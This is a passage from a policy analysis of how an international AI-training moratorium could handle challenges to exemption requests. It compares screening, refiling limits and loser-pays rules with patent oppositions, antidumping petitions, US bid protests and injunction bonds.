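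The patent owners argued that straw men let companies secretly break promises not to challenge a patent and avoid the consequences of losing. In Austria, for example, a party that lost at the EPO might be unable to raise the same issues again in a national case, but a company that had used a straw man could still raise them because it had never officially been a party.

The EPO Enlarged Board of Appeal nevertheless allowed straw men. It reasoned that the European Patent Convention lets "any person" file an opposition because removing invalid patents is in the public interest. An opponent does not need a personal interest, so its motives normally do not matter. The patent owner may have an economic interest in knowing who is behind the opposition, but the law does not protect that interest.

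The board made an exception for abuse of process. For example, a straw man may not act for the patent's owner or do the work of a professional representative without the required qualifications. The party that alleges abuse must prove it with "clear and convincing evidence," which is difficult when the evidence is a private agreement between the straw man and its client.

Patent owners have continued to complain about straw men, who file oppositions on behalf of someone else. K's Law's *T 1895/06* (2010) describes an owner who argued that a straw man had delayed the proceedings, and who questioned whether a hearing could be fair when only the opponent knew who its adversary was. In a later case, an opponent admitted that it was acting for a third party. Just Patent Law (2024) reports that the appeal board still accepted the opposition, because using a straw man is not in itself an abuse.

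### Timing and stand-ins under a moratorium

States could make challenges much less useful for delaying a rival by hearing them after approving a training run and letting the run continue in the meantime. State B would then gain from a challenge only if it won.

However, a patent is easier to take back than a trained model. The EPO can revoke a patent after 20 months, and competitors are then free to use the invention. A 60-day training run would end long before a ruling that took 20 months, or even Japan's 8.3 months. By then, the developer might have released the model or lost control of a copy. A late challenge would protect the public only if the deciding body could rule within weeks, or if the developer had to keep the model under guard until the ruling.

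Guarding the model would bring back part of the delay, since the developer could not sell it or use it freely. But the developer would have finished training by the time it won, so it would lose less than if it had to start the run after the ruling.

States could also divide challenges by the alleged harm. They might set one short period before approval for claims that the training itself would be dangerous, and hear all of these claims together. Complaints about paperwork or the later use of the model could wait until after approval. A rival would then try to present every complaint as a claim about dangerous training, so an official would have to sort the complaints quickly.

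A separate problem is that a state can ask an ally to file a challenge in its place. This would matter little under the MIRI draft, since the United States and China can each block a run without help. Under the earlier treaty draft, a state that needs partners on the Council to block an exemption could ask one of them to lead the opposition while it kept quiet.

Penalties are less effective when a state files challenges through an ally. If the deciding body fines the ally for repeated baseless challenges, or bars it from filing for a year, another ally can file the next one. The respondent may also retaliate against the ally instead of the state behind the challenge. An ally would take these risks only in return for something, such as military protection or cheap loans, but a great power may already provide both.

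Proving who is behind a challenge would be at least as hard as it is at the EPO. Identical wording in two filings, like the identical photocopier marks in Japan, might show that governments had worked together. But allies also share intelligence and technical advice when they are sincerely worried, and a government asked to file a challenge might come to believe in it.

Rules that apply to the training run rather than the filer avoid the question of who is behind a challenge. If the deciding body hears all challenges to a run together, an extra filing adds little delay. The yearly cap on inspections in both draft agreements is a rule of this kind.

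Even under these rules, a state hiding a dangerous project could ask a friendly government to request inspections of harmless sites until the year's quota ran out. The EPO Enlarged Board of Appeal barred opponents who secretly act for the patent's owner, but enforcing that ban depends on evidence of the arrangement. Instead of relying on a similar ban, the deciding body could keep a few inspections outside the quota for cases with strong evidence of danger.

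## Evidentiary thresholds and early screening

A screen is an early check that lets officials reject a weak challenge before it delays anyone. India's patent office has tried to do this since 2024. The rules for a screen set out what the filer must show, who judges it and how quickly, and whether the respondent must stop work while waiting for the decision.

In the running example, State B expects to gain $345 million from challenging State A's training run when there is no screen. Suppose a screen stops four out of five challenges of this kind, so that a, the chance of passing, is 0.2:

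G = 0.2 × [$5m × 60 + 0.1 × $500m − 0] − $5m − 0 = $65m

The screen cuts State B's gain by about four-fifths, but State B still files challenges. It would stop only if its chance of passing the screen fell below 1 in 70.

This calculation assumes that State A keeps training until the official decides. If the run must stop on the day of the filing and the official takes 14 days, State B gains $70 million from those two weeks whatever the decision. Its expected gain rises to $135 million if a challenge that passes still brings the full 60-day stay. Even with no chance of passing, State B would make $65 million.

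### Article 5 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement

Under Article 5 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, a petition must include evidence of dumping, of injury to the domestic industry, and of a causal link between them. "Simple assertion, unsubstantiated by relevant evidence," is not enough. The petitioner has to supply only the information reasonably available to it, since few companies know a foreign competitor's costs. Officials in the importing country then check whether the evidence is accurate and adequate.

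The petitioner also needs support from other domestic producers. Its supporters must account for more than half the output of producers that take a side, and at least 25 percent of the industry's total output. The table applies both tests to three invented industries.

| Supporters' share of output | Opponents' share | Supporters' share among those taking a side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 60% | May proceed |
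| 20% | 5% | 80% | Fails the 25% test |
| 30% | 35% | 46% | Fails the 50% test |

These tests show whether the petitioner represents its industry, which is weak evidence of how strong its case is. If a moratorium required several states to sponsor each challenge, a small country with good evidence but few allies might not find enough sponsors.

Article 5 requires officials to reject a petition promptly once they see too little evidence of dumping or injury, but it sets no deadline for deciding whether to open an investigation. They must end a case immediately if the dumping margin is below 2 percent of the export price or if the imports are negligible, which normally means that the country supplies less than 3 percent of all imports of the product. Once officials open an investigation, they should finish it within a year and must finish it within 18 months.

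Most of the harm to the exporter comes after the screen. Officials may impose provisional duties only after they open an investigation. Until then, they must notify the exporter's government but avoid publicizing the petition. States could copy the rule on publicity, because news of a challenge might scare off a developer's investors even if the training run continued.

In the United States, some of the burden can still arrive early. Thomsen (2015) explains in *Trends in U.S. Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Petition Filings* that the Trade Commission begins its own investigation as soon as a company files a petition, before the Commerce Department has decided whether to open a case. The Commission drops the investigation if Commerce decides not to open one. An exporter may therefore have to start preparing its defense before Commerce has accepted the petition.

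Thomsen counts 266 petitions for antidumping or anti-subsidy duties from 1993 to 2013. They led to 764 investigations because one petition can name several countries and request both kinds of duty. We can't tell from these totals how many petitions Commerce rejected, because the Trade Commission starts work even on petitions that Commerce rejects. The next step, the Commission's preliminary injury ruling, stopped few petitions in the early 1980s.

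Petitioners also choose when to file. The filing date determines which period's data officials examine, and Thomsen finds that companies tend to file late in the month and late in the quarter. A state with doubts about a training run could similarly hold back its evidence until the week before the run starts, when a delay would be most disruptive. A deadline for raising facts that were already in the application would make this harder.

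### The "reasonable likelihood" test for American patents

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes much more detailed figures on how it screens challenges. Its main counterpart to a European post-grant opposition is the inter partes review, in which a company may argue only that earlier patents or publications show the invention was not new or was obvious. Congress created this review in 2011 as a quick, cheap alternative to a lawsuit.

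The petitioner must show a "reasonable likelihood" of winning on at least one of the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what the owner controls. The patent office takes about six months to decide whether to open a review, and the owner can reply before then. If it opens one, judges from its Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB) hear the case and usually rule within another year. To win at this stage, the petitioner must prove that it is more likely right than wrong.

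The patent stays in force during the review, but the owner may still face a delay. More than 80 percent of reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the petitioner also challenges the patent, and the court may pause that lawsuit until the review ends. If it does, an owner that wins the review has still lost at least 18 months, according to the Federal Register's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2025), in which the USPTO proposed stricter limits on petitions.

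The table shows how many petitions passed the screen, based on USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026). The American fiscal year starts in October.

| Fiscal year | Reviews opened | Petitions refused | Share opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 769 | 398 | 66% |
| 2023 | 752 | 375 | 67% |
| 2024 | 740 | 347 | 68% |
| 2025 | 616 | 619 | 50% |
| 2026, to June | 314 | 509 | 38% |

Until 2024, about two-thirds of petitions passed early screening, and most of the challenges that reached a final decision had merit. The March edition of USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026) covers 244 final decisions from October 2025 to March 2026. Judges struck down every claim at issue in 149 of them, upheld every claim in 49, and reached mixed results in the other 46. Because a review takes about a year, most of these cases had passed the screen before the office tightened it.

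### Repeat challenges and reused arguments

A screen is much weaker if the filer can refile after each failure. Suppose State B has a 20 percent chance of passing each time and files until it succeeds. It needs five attempts on average, which cost $25 million, and its expected gain is $325 million, only $20 million less than with no screen. This calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of passing regardless of earlier failures, and that State B succeeds before the run is over.

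American patent law limits second attempts through estoppel, which applies once a review ends in a final decision. In a later review or lawsuit, the petitioner may not use arguments that it raised, or reasonably could have raised, the first time. But a petition that fails the screen never gets a final decision, so estoppel does not stop the petitioner from trying again. The USPTO adopted separate guidelines against repeat petitions in 2017.

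Estoppel also binds only the petitioner and parties closely connected to it, as C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026) points out, so others can still challenge the same patent. C4IP, which campaigns for strong patents, cites a USPTO study in which 35 percent of petitions challenged a patent that an earlier petition had targeted. Some petitioners get around estoppel in court by presenting a physical product in place of the nearly identical patent they relied on before.

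Repeat petitions are not necessarily harassment. An owner that sues ten companies over one patent should expect several of them to challenge it, and a company may need two petitions to fit all its arguments because the office limits the length of each petition. Still, 56 percent of Apple's petitions challenged patent claims that Apple had already challenged, according to a 2018 study by Carlson and Schultz that C4IP cites.

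The USPTO justified its proposed rules with a calculation. If 70 percent of experts would uphold a patent, it has a 70 percent chance of surviving one fresh review but only a 49 percent chance of surviving two. By the same arithmetic, a training run with a 90 percent chance of surviving each challenge would probably lose at least one of the first seven. The calculation assumes that each panel decides independently. Panels that see the same evidence will often agree, so the true risk would grow more slowly with each challenge.

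Under the proposal, a petitioner would have to promise not to argue elsewhere that the invention was old or obvious. USPTO would also refuse to review claims that had already survived certain earlier challenges, including those brought by others, except in extraordinary circumstances. Fish & Richardson's *USPTO’s Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review* reports that the proposal drew more than 11,000 comments and that USPTO sent a final version for White House review in July 2026. In mid-October, supporters were still urging the administration to finish it, according to McDermott's *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (2026).

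For training runs, a ban on refiling would work better if it applied to the evidence rather than the state. Once an official had rejected a set of facts about a run, no state could submit them again without new evidence. This would prevent a state whose challenge had failed from having an ally refile it. However, a state hiding a bad project could have an ally file a deliberately poor challenge to block later ones, so the ban should cover only the evidence the official examined.

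### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

The law sets a minimum standard for opening a review, but it also lets the USPTO director refuse a petition that meets the standard. In March 2025, Acting Director Coke Morgan Stewart took charge of these discretionary refusals and widened the grounds for them, according to RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion*. Although petitions had not suddenly become worse, the share that led to a review fell to 20 percent that August, as Johnson reports in *PTAB Statistics Through Two Months of FY 2026*.

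One new ground for refusing petitions was "settled expectations," the idea that an owner who has held a patent for years can count on keeping it. DeFosse, Smith and Kasai, in *Data Undermines USPTO's Settled Expectations Doctrine*, examined 71 of Stewart's decisions on patents at least six years old. She refused the petition at least partly on this ground in 64 of them, though a patent's age has little to do with whether the office should have granted it.

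Stewart's successor, John Squires, also took over the decisions on the merits in October 2025. By the following June, the office had refused 407 of 681 petitions on discretionary grounds. It accepted 314 (75 percent) of the 416 petitions that it judged on the merits or other considerations. Four out of five refusals were therefore discretionary. If the 407 petitions had passed on the merits at the same rate, about 307 would have been accepted. The number could be lower if the director tended to refuse weaker cases.

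Stewart defends the stricter approach in *IP at a Crossroads* (2026), arguing that companies had used reviews to attack the strongest patents and to add an extra layer of litigation. Challenging a patent often costs much less than defending one, so a series of petitions can put heavy pressure on a startup, a university or an individual inventor. On this view, even a petition with a fair chance of success can do harm if a court is already hearing the same dispute.

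Gedlu and Mullin (2026) take the opposite view in *Why Fewer People Are Challenging Bad Patents*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They describe reviews as an important defense against lawsuits based on poor software patents. Companies filed 395 petitions in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, compared with 1,433 in all of fiscal 2025, a figure from the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2025).

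Squires and Duffy (2026), in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, report that the office's discretionary refusals fell from about 60 percent of petitions in June 2025 to 15 percent in September 2026, which they attribute to petitioners adapting to the new policy. That may mean that companies stopped filing duplicate challenges, or that companies with good cases gave up. The refusal rate doesn't show which happened, because it counts only the petitions that companies still file.

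Some challengers have instead requested reexamination, in which the office checks a patent again with little involvement from the challenger. These requests more than doubled in early 2026, according to Manatt's *The PTAB Shake-Up One Year Later*. But Law360's *USPTO Clamping Down Reexam Bids After IPR Denials* reports that the office rejected one request because it reused arguments from a petition that the director had refused on discretionary grounds. A challenger can therefore be denied reexamination even if the office never ruled on the merits of its earlier petition.

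Courts have given challengers little help. In November 2025, a federal appeals court denied three requests to intervene (RPX, *Federal Circuit Rejects Challenges of PTAB’s “Settled Expectations” Rule*, 2025). Tesla then asked the Supreme Court to review the refusal of its petitions, with support from computer, car and retail industry groups (Brachmann, *Computer, Automotive and Retail Industries Support Tesla’s Cert Petition*, 2026).

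Broad discretion would be riskier in a dispute between states. The factors in the American screen include domestic manufacturing and whether a small business is involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *Director Squires Reinforces PTAB’s “Alternative to Litigation” Approach with IPR Denial*. A country may favor its own factories in its own patent system. But if an official from one power could reject challenges to that power's training runs on similar grounds, its rivals would have little reason to trust the screen.

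### The price of a stricter screen

A stricter screen catches more strategic challenges but also rejects more genuine ones. Suppose states file 20 genuine challenges and 80 strategic ones. A loose screen passes 90 percent of the genuine challenges and 30 percent of the strategic ones. A strict screen passes 60 percent of the genuine challenges and 5 percent of the strategic ones. The last row shows State B's expected gain if its challenge were as likely to pass as other strategic ones.

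| | Loose screen | Strict screen |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine challenges that pass | 18 | 12 |
| Strategic challenges that pass | 24 | 4 |
| Genuine share of those that pass | 43% | 75% |
| Genuine challenges rejected | 2 | 8 |
| State B's expected gain | $100 million | $12.5 million |

With the strict screen, three out of four challenges that go forward are genuine, but 40 percent of the genuine challenges never get a hearing. State B still profits from filing, so the strict screen alone would not stop it.

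Moving from the loose screen to the strict one stops 20 more strategic challenges and six more genuine ones. The strict screen is worthwhile if stopping a genuine challenge is less than about 3.3 times as harmful as allowing a needless delay. A patent office might accept that trade-off, because a company that later gets sued can still attack the patent in court. The loose screen is clearly better for someone who believes, as Scher and colleagues do, that one bad training run could kill everyone.

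The right choice also depends on what share of challenges are genuine before screening. If half were, then even with the loose screen, 75 percent of the challenges that passed would be genuine. But nobody would know the true share, and each government would probably estimate it differently. Countries would want a strict screen if they expected to be the usual target and a loose one if they expected to file often.

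The pass rates would also change, because strategic filers could learn from experience what officials want to see. Officials would screen the evidence rather than the filer's motives, so a strategic challenge with real proof of danger should pass.

### What a state could show about a training run

The two draft agreements require "credible information" for an inspection but don't define the term. Some useful evidence would already be in the respondent's application. In the drug-discovery example, State B could identify the general text and computer code in the training data and ask why a medical model needs them. It could also train a small model, below the ceiling, on a similar mixture to show what abilities the mixture produces.

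Such an experiment would carry limited weight. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and that some major algorithmic improvements benefit small and large runs differently. State A could fairly answer that State B's small model proves little about the real one. Tests on finished models are also limited, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that the science of evaluating models may be too immature to establish many of their important properties.

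A state could more easily prove that a rival's exemption application is false than that the finished model would be dangerous. It might claim that a data center holds more chips than the rival declared, or that the code includes a training method missing from the application. Inspectors can check claims like these. A screen could therefore require the challenger to name a specific fact, explain how it knows that fact, and say what inspectors should find if the claim is right.

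Numerical cut-offs, like those in Article 5, would speed up screening, but a percentage cut-off would be a poor choice. If officials ignored discrepancies below 2 percent, a developer with permission for a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP could hide 10^23 FLOP, ten times the level at which both drafts start to require approval.

Outsiders can find some evidence in public records. Scher suggests tracking chip rentals, hiring and research papers. Employees may know more, and he proposes secure channels for whistleblowers, asylum for their families and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Rewards could also attract false reports, and a rival's intelligence agency could pose as a whistleblower, so an anonymous tip should probably not stop a run unless other evidence supports it.

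### Secret intelligence and who could judge it

A state's best evidence may come from a spy or an intercepted message, especially if the respondent is hiding something. Physical traces can be faint. Scher cites a finding that developers created about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Large training runs are easier to spot, but Scher and Thiergart note that a government could spread one across many small data centers.

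A filer that reveals how it knows about a secret project may lose its source. If it withholds the evidence, it may fail the screen even if it is right. A demanding standard of proof could therefore reject the best-informed challenges. But an official who accepted "we have secret evidence" would have no way to screen out bluffs. Governments can also be wrong about their own intelligence. In February 2003, the United States presented intercepted calls and satellite images to the UN Security Council as proof of Iraqi weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

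Antidumping officials handle a milder version of this problem, because companies don't want competitors to see their prices or customer lists. Under Article 6.5 of the WTO's antidumping agreement, a company can submit such information in confidence but must normally provide a public summary detailed enough for the other side to understand its substance. If officials think the secrecy is unjustified and the company refuses to release even a summary, they may disregard the information unless other sources confirm it.

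A summary of confidential evidence protects commercial data, such as a price list, better than it protects an intelligence source. If only six engineers know that a laboratory has changed its training data, and a summary mentions the change, the laboratory can look for the source among those six. Antidumping officials can also read the full version of the evidence, whereas a government might refuse to show raw intelligence to an international body whose staff include a rival's citizens.

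The deciding body could partly avoid this problem by treating intelligence as a tip. State B might privately ask inspectors to count the chips in a particular building, without explaining why. If they found more than State A had declared, the ruling could rest on their count alone. Naming the building would still reveal something, but less than handing over an intercepted message would. The inspectors would need a routine reason to visit, or State A could guess that someone had tipped them off.

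Technical checks could also protect the respondent's secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe rerunning parts of a declared training run in a data center that both countries trust, to see whether the results match the declaration. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a developer's code and report only signs of a violation. But somebody would have to check that the system read all the code and that nobody had manipulated it. As of 2024, most of the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed needed years of further research.

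Someone would still have to decide which tips justify a check. For search warrants, Scher suggests an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. A similar judge could screen challenges to training runs, but the two governments would have to agree on the judge before any dispute arose. Otherwise, a respondent could stall by rejecting every candidate. A different judge should decide the final case. USPTO's November 2026 policy separates these roles by assigning a new panel once a review begins, so no judge has to defend an earlier decision to open it.

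A judge from a neutral country would still need technical advice. Scher estimates that the people relevant to frontier AI development number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and many of them work for companies in the United States and China. The judge could hear one adviser from each country and ask both to put their disagreements in writing within a few days. An adviser could still exaggerate the danger to help a challenge succeed, but the other could respond before the run had to stop.

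## Making the losing state pay

A state that loses a challenge could owe three sums: the respondent's legal costs, the deciding body's costs for judges and inspectors, and the respondent's losses from the delay. Legal costs are the easiest to prove because they are invoiced, but the delay may matter far more. In the running example, State A might spend $10 million on its defense, while State B gains $300 million from the 60-day stay.

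Neither draft agreement makes a losing state pay any of this. In European patent oppositions, too, each side normally bears its own costs.

### Who sues when the loser pays

Shavell's *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (1981) compares the usual American rule, under which each side pays its own lawyers, with the British rule, under which the loser pays for both. In its main example, a plaintiff hopes to win $10,000 in a trial that would cost the plaintiff $1,000 and the defendant $1,500. The table shows the plaintiff's expected legal costs.

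| Plaintiff's chance of winning | Each side pays its own | Loser pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 | $2,375 |
| 60% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 75% | $1,000 | $625 |

In this example, the British rule makes suing cheaper for plaintiffs with more than a 60 percent chance of winning and more expensive for everyone else. That threshold equals the defendant's share of the total legal costs, so it would be 50 percent if both sides spent the same amount.

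With $10,000 at stake, a plaintiff needs at least a 10 percent chance of winning to make suing worthwhile under the American rule, and 20 percent under the British rule. But the British rule makes some small, strong claims worth bringing. A plaintiff with a 75 percent chance of winning $900 can expect an award of $675, which covers the expected costs only under the British rule, where the loser pays.

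Once someone has sued, the British rule can make a trial more likely. Suppose the defendant thinks the plaintiff has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the plaintiff thinks it is 72 percent. Their estimates of what the case is worth differ by $2,200. Under the American rule, settling saves them a combined $2,500 in legal costs, so they can agree on a price. Under the British rule, each expects the other to pay much of the bill, so together they expect to save only $1,950 by settling, and they go to court. If states responded similarly, they would bring fewer challenges, but more would run to a full ruling, which could lengthen each stay.

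Shavell's model holds each side's legal costs fixed, but in practice the parties choose how much to spend. Under the British rule, a side with a 60 percent chance of winning expects to bear only 40 cents of each extra dollar it spends on lawyers. Winning is also worth more, because the loser pays both sides' costs. The rule may therefore reduce the number of cases but make each one more expensive, and economists can't reliably predict which effect will be larger.

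In the formula for State B's gain, State B never recovers its $5 million filing cost, even if it wins, which makes the formula harsher on filers than the British rule. Shavell finds that a one-sided rule like this produces the fewest suits of the four he compares. States could refund a winning filer's costs, but a $5 million refund would hardly influence a government that values winning at $500 million.

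### Florida's malpractice experiment

Florida applied a loser-pays rule to medical malpractice claims from 1980 to 1985. The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes compared insurance claims that fell under the rule with claims that did not. Patients dropped more of their claims under the rule, but defendants spent more on the cases that went to court.

In a follow-up study, Hughes and Snyder found that patients who went to trial under the rule won more often and received larger awards, and that settlements were larger too. This fits the theory that weak claims disappear first. However, a defendant who would have to pay both sides' lawyers after losing also has a reason to offer more, so larger settlements alone don't show that the claims were stronger.

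Florida's doctors had supported the loser-pays rule, but their association later favored repeal. Patients who won could collect large legal fees from doctors' insurers, while many who lost couldn't pay. A loser-pays rule is a weak deterrent if the losers can't pay or nobody can make them.

### Protests over American defense contracts

A company that loses a bid for a US government contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has 100 days to decide. A timely protest normally stops the agency from proceeding with the new contract, though a senior official can override this, for example if the work is urgent. The agency may extend the old contract in the meantime, in which case the company already doing the work (the incumbent) earns money from the delay.

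Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports a feeling in the market, "whether true or not," that incumbents protest for this reason. A RAND study gives some reason to doubt it. In protests over orders placed under existing contracts, 71 percent of incumbents got some relief, compared with 42 percent of other companies. Incumbents may know more about the work and notice more of the agency's mistakes. A company can still have both a strong case and a reason to want delay.

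Congress first tried to charge for failed protests in December 2017. The law required the Defense Department to run a pilot program that would recover its costs of handling protests from companies with revenues above $250 million if GAO denied their protests. Congress repealed the program in January 2021, before the department had collected anything, so we can't tell whether it would have deterred anyone.

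In December 2024, Congress asked GAO how a losing company could pay the Defense Department's costs, GAO's own costs and the winning bidder's lost profits. GAO (2025) replied that the data were not available, because the department did not track what protests cost it and companies were reluctant to disclose their profits. GAO also advised against a standard charge based on a contract's value, because legal costs depend more on the number and complexity of the issues.

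GAO pointed out that a stay often postpones a company's profit without reducing it, since the agency can move the whole contract to a later period. But the company may still have to pay idle staff and subcontractors while it waits. An AI developer would have similar bills, and it might also lose its lead, which extending its permit could not restore.

GAO also worried about its own independence. If losing companies had to pay GAO's costs, they might suspect it of dismissing protests for the money. States could suspect the same of an international body that charged losing filers but not losing respondents. Members could avoid this by funding the body through fixed annual dues.

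GAO did not endorse any charge, warning that companies might stop protesting, stop bidding or raise their prices to cover the risk. It did outline two options for Congress. One was a contract clause that would let the Defense Department take back an incumbent's profit from the stay if the incumbent's protest had no reasonable basis. The other would let GAO make companies pay for baseless protests case by case. The department told GAO that the clause's costs would outweigh its benefits, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth supported recovering incumbents' profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contract Protest Overhaul Pushed Even as Challenges Drop*.

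*FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* explains that the House first proposed making incumbent contractors give up their profits when GAO dismissed their protests, but Congress settled on a weaker rule. Section 875 of the defense act signed in December 2025 lets the Defense Department withhold up to 5 percent of an incumbent's payments during its protest. The incumbent forfeits the money if GAO dismisses the protest for lack of any reasonable legal or factual basis.

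An incumbent could still profit from a baseless protest under this rule. Suppose it receives $100,000 a day and keeps 10 percent as profit, which is within the range GAO cites for government contracts. Protests that end before the agency has to file a full response last 23 days on average. In that time, the incumbent earns $230,000 and forfeits at most $115,000. If it makes its case just strong enough to get a full decision, which takes 78 days on average, it earns $780,000 and forfeits nothing even if it loses. Legal fees reduce these gains, so a protest over a small contract may not be profitable.

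Turner, in *Five Percent to Stay Quiet*, objects that the rule puts a price on legitimate challenges. Respondents to GAO's survey warned that charging for failed protests could push more cases into the Court of Federal Claims, where they might take longer and cost more.

Nobody has been able to test these predictions yet. PilieroMazza's *Loser Pays* reported in the summer of 2026 that the Defense Department had missed a June deadline to put the rule into effect. In July, the General Services Administration asked Congress to extend the rule to civilian agencies, citing concern that incumbents file meritless protests to gain an automatic 100-day extension.

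Protests over defense contracts fell 48 percent from 2015 to 2024, with no loser-pays rule in force. GAO suggests that better explanations for losing bidders, a higher minimum value for some protests and a filing fee may have contributed. The fee was $350 in 2018 and is now $500, which would hardly discourage a company fighting over a billion-dollar contract. A government that explains its decision well may avoid some challenges without penalizing anyone. State A could do the same by explaining why its medical model needs general text.

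It can also be hard to tell which state lost. GAO upheld only 53 of the 380 protests it ruled on in fiscal 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025). But protesters got some relief in 52 percent of cases, including those where the agency took corrective action on its own. If State A removed some suspicious data after a challenge and then got its permit, a rule based only on the final decision would make State B pay for a challenge that had worked.

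If a losing filer has to pay a daily charge for delay, the charge should probably exclude any days of delay that the deciding body caused. GAO, for example, closed for 43 days in late 2025 because of a government shutdown and extended its deadlines by up to 43 days for 249 pending protests.

### Cost awards in investor-state arbitration

Many investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government before an international tribunal. The rules of the UN Commission on International Trade Law require the loser, in principle, to pay the arbitration costs, though the tribunal may divide them. Tribunals at the World Bank's arbitration center have wider discretion. Since 2022, the center's rules have normally required a company to pay the government's reasonable costs if the tribunal finds the company's claim manifestly without legal merit.

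The tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules in 2010 and lost in 2016. Uruguay had spent about $10 million on its defense, the same amount as State A in the running example. The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million of this and all of the tribunal's costs. The prospect of such an award makes it easier for a small country to fight a rich opponent's weak claim to the end.

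The award did not compensate other governments for delays linked to the tobacco disputes. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would require plain cigarette packs, but waited for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's version. Its rules took effect in 2018. If tobacco companies hoped to discourage other countries, reimbursing one government's legal costs was a small expense for a five-year delay in another. A challenge to one training run could likewise lead other states to postpone theirs, and they would not be entitled to compensation because they would not be parties to the dispute.

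### The Byrd Amendment

The United States once paid filers instead of charging them. Under the Byrd Amendment, which Congress passed in October 2000, the government distributed antidumping and anti-subsidy duties to the American companies that had supported the petitions for them. By 2004, it had paid out about $1 billion, roughly half of it to five companies.

The United States opened 47 antidumping investigations in 2000 and 77 in 2001. The American steel industry was in crisis in 2001 and brought many of the cases, so the increase may not have come from paying companies to file. The number then fell to 35 in 2002 and 12 in 2005, although the payments continued. These totals therefore don't show that the amendment caused a lasting increase in petitions, and they can't show how many there would have been without it.

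The payments gave companies a clearer reason to sign a petition that someone else had started. Companies that opposed the petition or stayed neutral got no share of the duties. The bearing maker SKF opposed a petition and sued after it received nothing, but an appeals court upheld the law in 2009. Early screening requires a petition to have support from a minimum share of the industry, and that support is a less useful test if the government pays companies to give it.

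The WTO ruled against the amendment in 2003, and Congress repealed it in 2006, but goods imported through September 2007 still generated payments. If states fined a respondent for breaking a moratorium and gave the money to the filer, they would create a similar incentive. They could instead put the fines into a common fund for inspections.

### Charging for the delay itself

Courts already make some litigants pay for delays they cause. A patent holder that accuses a competitor of infringement may ask a judge to stop the competitor's sales until the trial. Such an order, called a preliminary injunction, resembles a stay on a training run. If the judge grants it and the patent holder then loses at trial, the competitor has needlessly missed months of sales.

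In American federal courts, the company that wants the injunction normally has to provide security, often a bond from an insurer. The bond pays the competitor's losses if the court later finds that the injunction was wrong. Most courts limit compensation to the value of the bond, so a judge who sets it too low leaves the competitor with part of the loss. English judges usually require the company to give a cross-undertaking, which is a promise to pay whatever damages the court later orders. They can also ask for security if they doubt that the company could pay.

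These payments can be large. In 2006, the French drug company Servier got an English injunction that stopped Apotex from selling a generic version of its blood pressure drug perindopril. A judge found Servier's patent invalid in 2007, and the court awarded Apotex £17.5 million the following year. To set the amount, the court had to estimate how much Apotex would have sold, and at what price, without the injunction.

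Servier had to pay because its injunction turned out to be unjustified, and Apotex did not need to prove bad faith. Not having to prove bad faith is an advantage in disputes between states, where motives are hard to prove. A company also takes on this liability only if it asks for an injunction, so it can avoid the risk by letting its competitor continue and suing for damages later.

States could give a filer the same choice. If State B wanted the run to stop, it would have to post security for the delay. Otherwise, the run would continue during the challenge, and State B would risk only State A's legal costs. That would reduce State B's expected gain to $36 million. But a state that sincerely thought the training was dangerous would need the stay most, and it would have to post security to get it.

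Governments are often exempt from these rules at home. The United States doesn't have to provide security when it seeks an injunction in its own courts, and English courts often excuse public authorities that are enforcing the law. These exemptions are meant to keep fear of the cost from deterring officials who act for the public. A state that challenges a dangerous training run would argue, perhaps rightly, that it should be exempt for the same reason.

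### What State B and an honest filer would owe

The table applies different charges to the running example. "Idle chips" is a charge of $3.8 million, the estimated cost of renting the chips for a run at five times the ceiling while they sit unused for 60 days. The full charge of $310 million covers legal costs and $300 million for the delay. The honest filer also values winning at $500 million but gains nothing from the delay, so v is 0.

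| Filer | Chance of winning | Sum owed after a loss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State B | 10% | Nothing | $345 million |
| State B | 10% | Legal costs, $10 million | $336 million |
| State B | 10% | Legal costs and idle chips, $13.8 million | $333 million |
| State B | 10% | Full charge, $310 million | $66 million |
| Honest filer | 70% | Full charge, $310 million | $252 million |
| Honest filer | 30% | Full charge, $310 million | −$72 million |

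Legal costs barely affect State B's decision. Even the full charge leaves it with $66 million, because it keeps the benefit of the delay and might still win the case. State B would stop filing only if the charge exceeded $383 million.

The full charge discourages honest filers much more than strategic ones. An honest filer needs a 39 percent chance of winning to break even, while State B needs less than 2 percent. State B can pay the charge out of what it gains from the delay, but an honest filer has no such gain and would have to pay from its own budget. Charging for delay therefore removes most of the profit from a hopeless challenge, but it may also deter a state that has a 30 percent chance of being right about a real danger.

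Whether the charge deters an honest state from filing depends on how much that state thinks is at stake. If it values stopping a dangerous run at $5 billion, it will file with as little as a 6 percent chance of winning. A government that shared the fears of Scher and colleagues would set the value far higher, so the charge would hardly affect its decision. States with moderate concerns, for example about a model that might help with cyberattacks, are the most likely not to file.

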